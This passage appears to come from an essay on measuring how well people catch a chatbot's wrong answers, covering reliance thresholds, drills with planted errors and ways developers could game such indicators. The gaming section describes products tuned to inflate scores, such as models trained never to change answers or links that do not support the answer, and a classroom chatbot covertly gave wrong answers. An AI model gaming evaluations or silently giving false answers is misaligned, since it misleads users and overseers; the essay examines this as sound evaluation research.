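Each town receives 19,000 right answers and 1,000 wrong ones a week. Alder accepts 300 of the wrong answers and Birch accepts 950. Alder also rejects 570 more right answers than Birch does. If people in Alder each spend 20 minutes a week checking, they spend about half an hour for each additional wrong answer they reject compared with Birch.

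Birch might score higher in a satisfaction survey. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, users were highly satisfied even though they seldom looked at the sources, and even with chatbots whose references were less accurate.

The difference between the towns matters more if an update cuts the AI's accuracy to 80 percent. If people's habits stay the same, 93 percent of the answers Alder accepts are still right, compared with 81 percent in Birch. Out of 20,000 answers a week, the number Alder rejects rises from 1,460 to 3,440, so people there will probably notice that something has changed. In Birch, the number rises only from 240 to 360.

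### Setting thresholds without a baseline

Alder is clearly doing better than Birch, but it is harder to say how much error sensitivity is enough. Researchers seem to have no comparable figures for how often people noticed wrong answers before chatbots existed. Recent experiments are also a poor guide. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used lay participants and 7 only simulated the AI. Researchers also disagree on what to call the behaviour they measure. When someone drops a wrong answer for the AI's right one, they call it "appropriate reliance", "correct AI reliance" or "beneficial over-reliance", depending on which of the three main approaches they use.

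*Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* uses each person's own ability as the baseline. People over-rely if they follow advice on a problem they would have solved better alone. This baseline suits doctors who check an AI's work. But the careless patient knows no pharmacology, so by this definition she could accept every answer without over-relying. A fairer baseline for her is the best source she could reasonably have used instead, such as a pharmacist.

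Researchers can also base a threshold on how much harm people will tolerate. Suppose a hospital will tolerate staff accepting one wrong answer per 1,000 answers from its AI tool. If the tool is wrong 5 percent of the time, staff can miss no more than 2 percent of its errors. If it is wrong 1 percent of the time, they can miss 10 percent, and if it is wrong only once in 1,000 answers, they can miss every error. The threshold therefore has to change whenever the tool or its task changes. If people can't agree on a tolerable rate, researchers can still give the same group an equally difficult test each year and look for a decline.

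### Planting errors without doing harm

A planted error can mislead someone who acts on it. When an airport officer misses a planted weapon, nothing dangerous gets onto a plane, because the weapon exists only on the screen. But a false answer about taking two medicines together could put a patient in hospital, so nobody should plant one in a chatbot that patients are using.

*Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* proposes safeguards for running reliance drills in workplaces. In its example, an AI drafts doctors' emails to patients and inserts a small but important medical mistake in perhaps one in 1,000. The software stops the doctor from sending the email during the drill, and doctors can suspend drills in an emergency. Afterwards, investigators explain what happened, partly so that doctors don't start rejecting good advice. They also watch for damage to morale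 and for staff who avoid the drills by using unmonitored AI systems. For some work, such as commanding nuclear weapons, the paper rules out drills outside a separate training environment.

People should also know in advance that they may see planted errors. *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots* (2026) describes a classroom chatbot that sometimes rewrote its answers to be wrong, to teach students about AI's mistakes. Students couldn't turn this off, and nothing on the screen showed that it was happening. False answers are less dangerous in a lesson than in a clinic, but students still need to find out which answers were false. The design would also make it hard to compare students' error sensitivity, because those who had set up their chatbots poorly saw more errors.

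Telling people that errors may appear, but not when, is a reasonable compromise, though it may make them more alert than usual. Researchers could avoid deception by studying real mistakes instead of planting false answers. When a company corrects an error, it could ask users who had agreed to take part and had received the wrong answer whether they believed it and what they did. This would take longer and depend on people's memories.

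### Gaming and the trouble with a single score

If regulators or customers judge AI products by these indicators, developers will have reasons to improve the numbers without helping people rely on AI more appropriately. A company could attach a link to every answer, whether or not the linked page supports it. It could close complaints quickly by blocking only the exact question reported. It could train a model never to change its answers, which would raise its certificate grades. Vardi and Sedoc suggest looking for models that get uniformly high or low grades on very different questions, which would expose the crudest version of this.

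Independent testers can make their tests harder to game by keeping the questions secret and replacing them often. They should also measure results that are hard to fake, such as whether people who open a link reach the right verdict. But outsiders can't easily plant errors in a company's live product or see how its users respond. They would need the company's cooperation, or a panel of volunteers who let software record what they do.

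A single score would be even easier to game, because a company could raise it through whichever indicator was cheapest to improve. It would also hide what people need. Suppose one town scores 90 out of 100 for noticing errors and 30 for getting them corrected, while another scores 30 and 90. Both average 60, but the first needs a better way to complain and the second needs practice at spotting mistakes. Karnatak and colleagues similarly argue that an AI system's strength in one of their conditions can't make up for failure in another.

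An average also depends on weights, and no single set of weights suits every purpose. Quick corrections matter a lot for a voting deadline that thousands of people will look up, but do little for a patient who has already taken tablets because of a wrong answer. Researchers would do better to publish each indicator separately and break it down by subject, such as medicine and voting. Readers could then see, for example, that people in a town notice most wrong answers about local elections but almost none about drugs.
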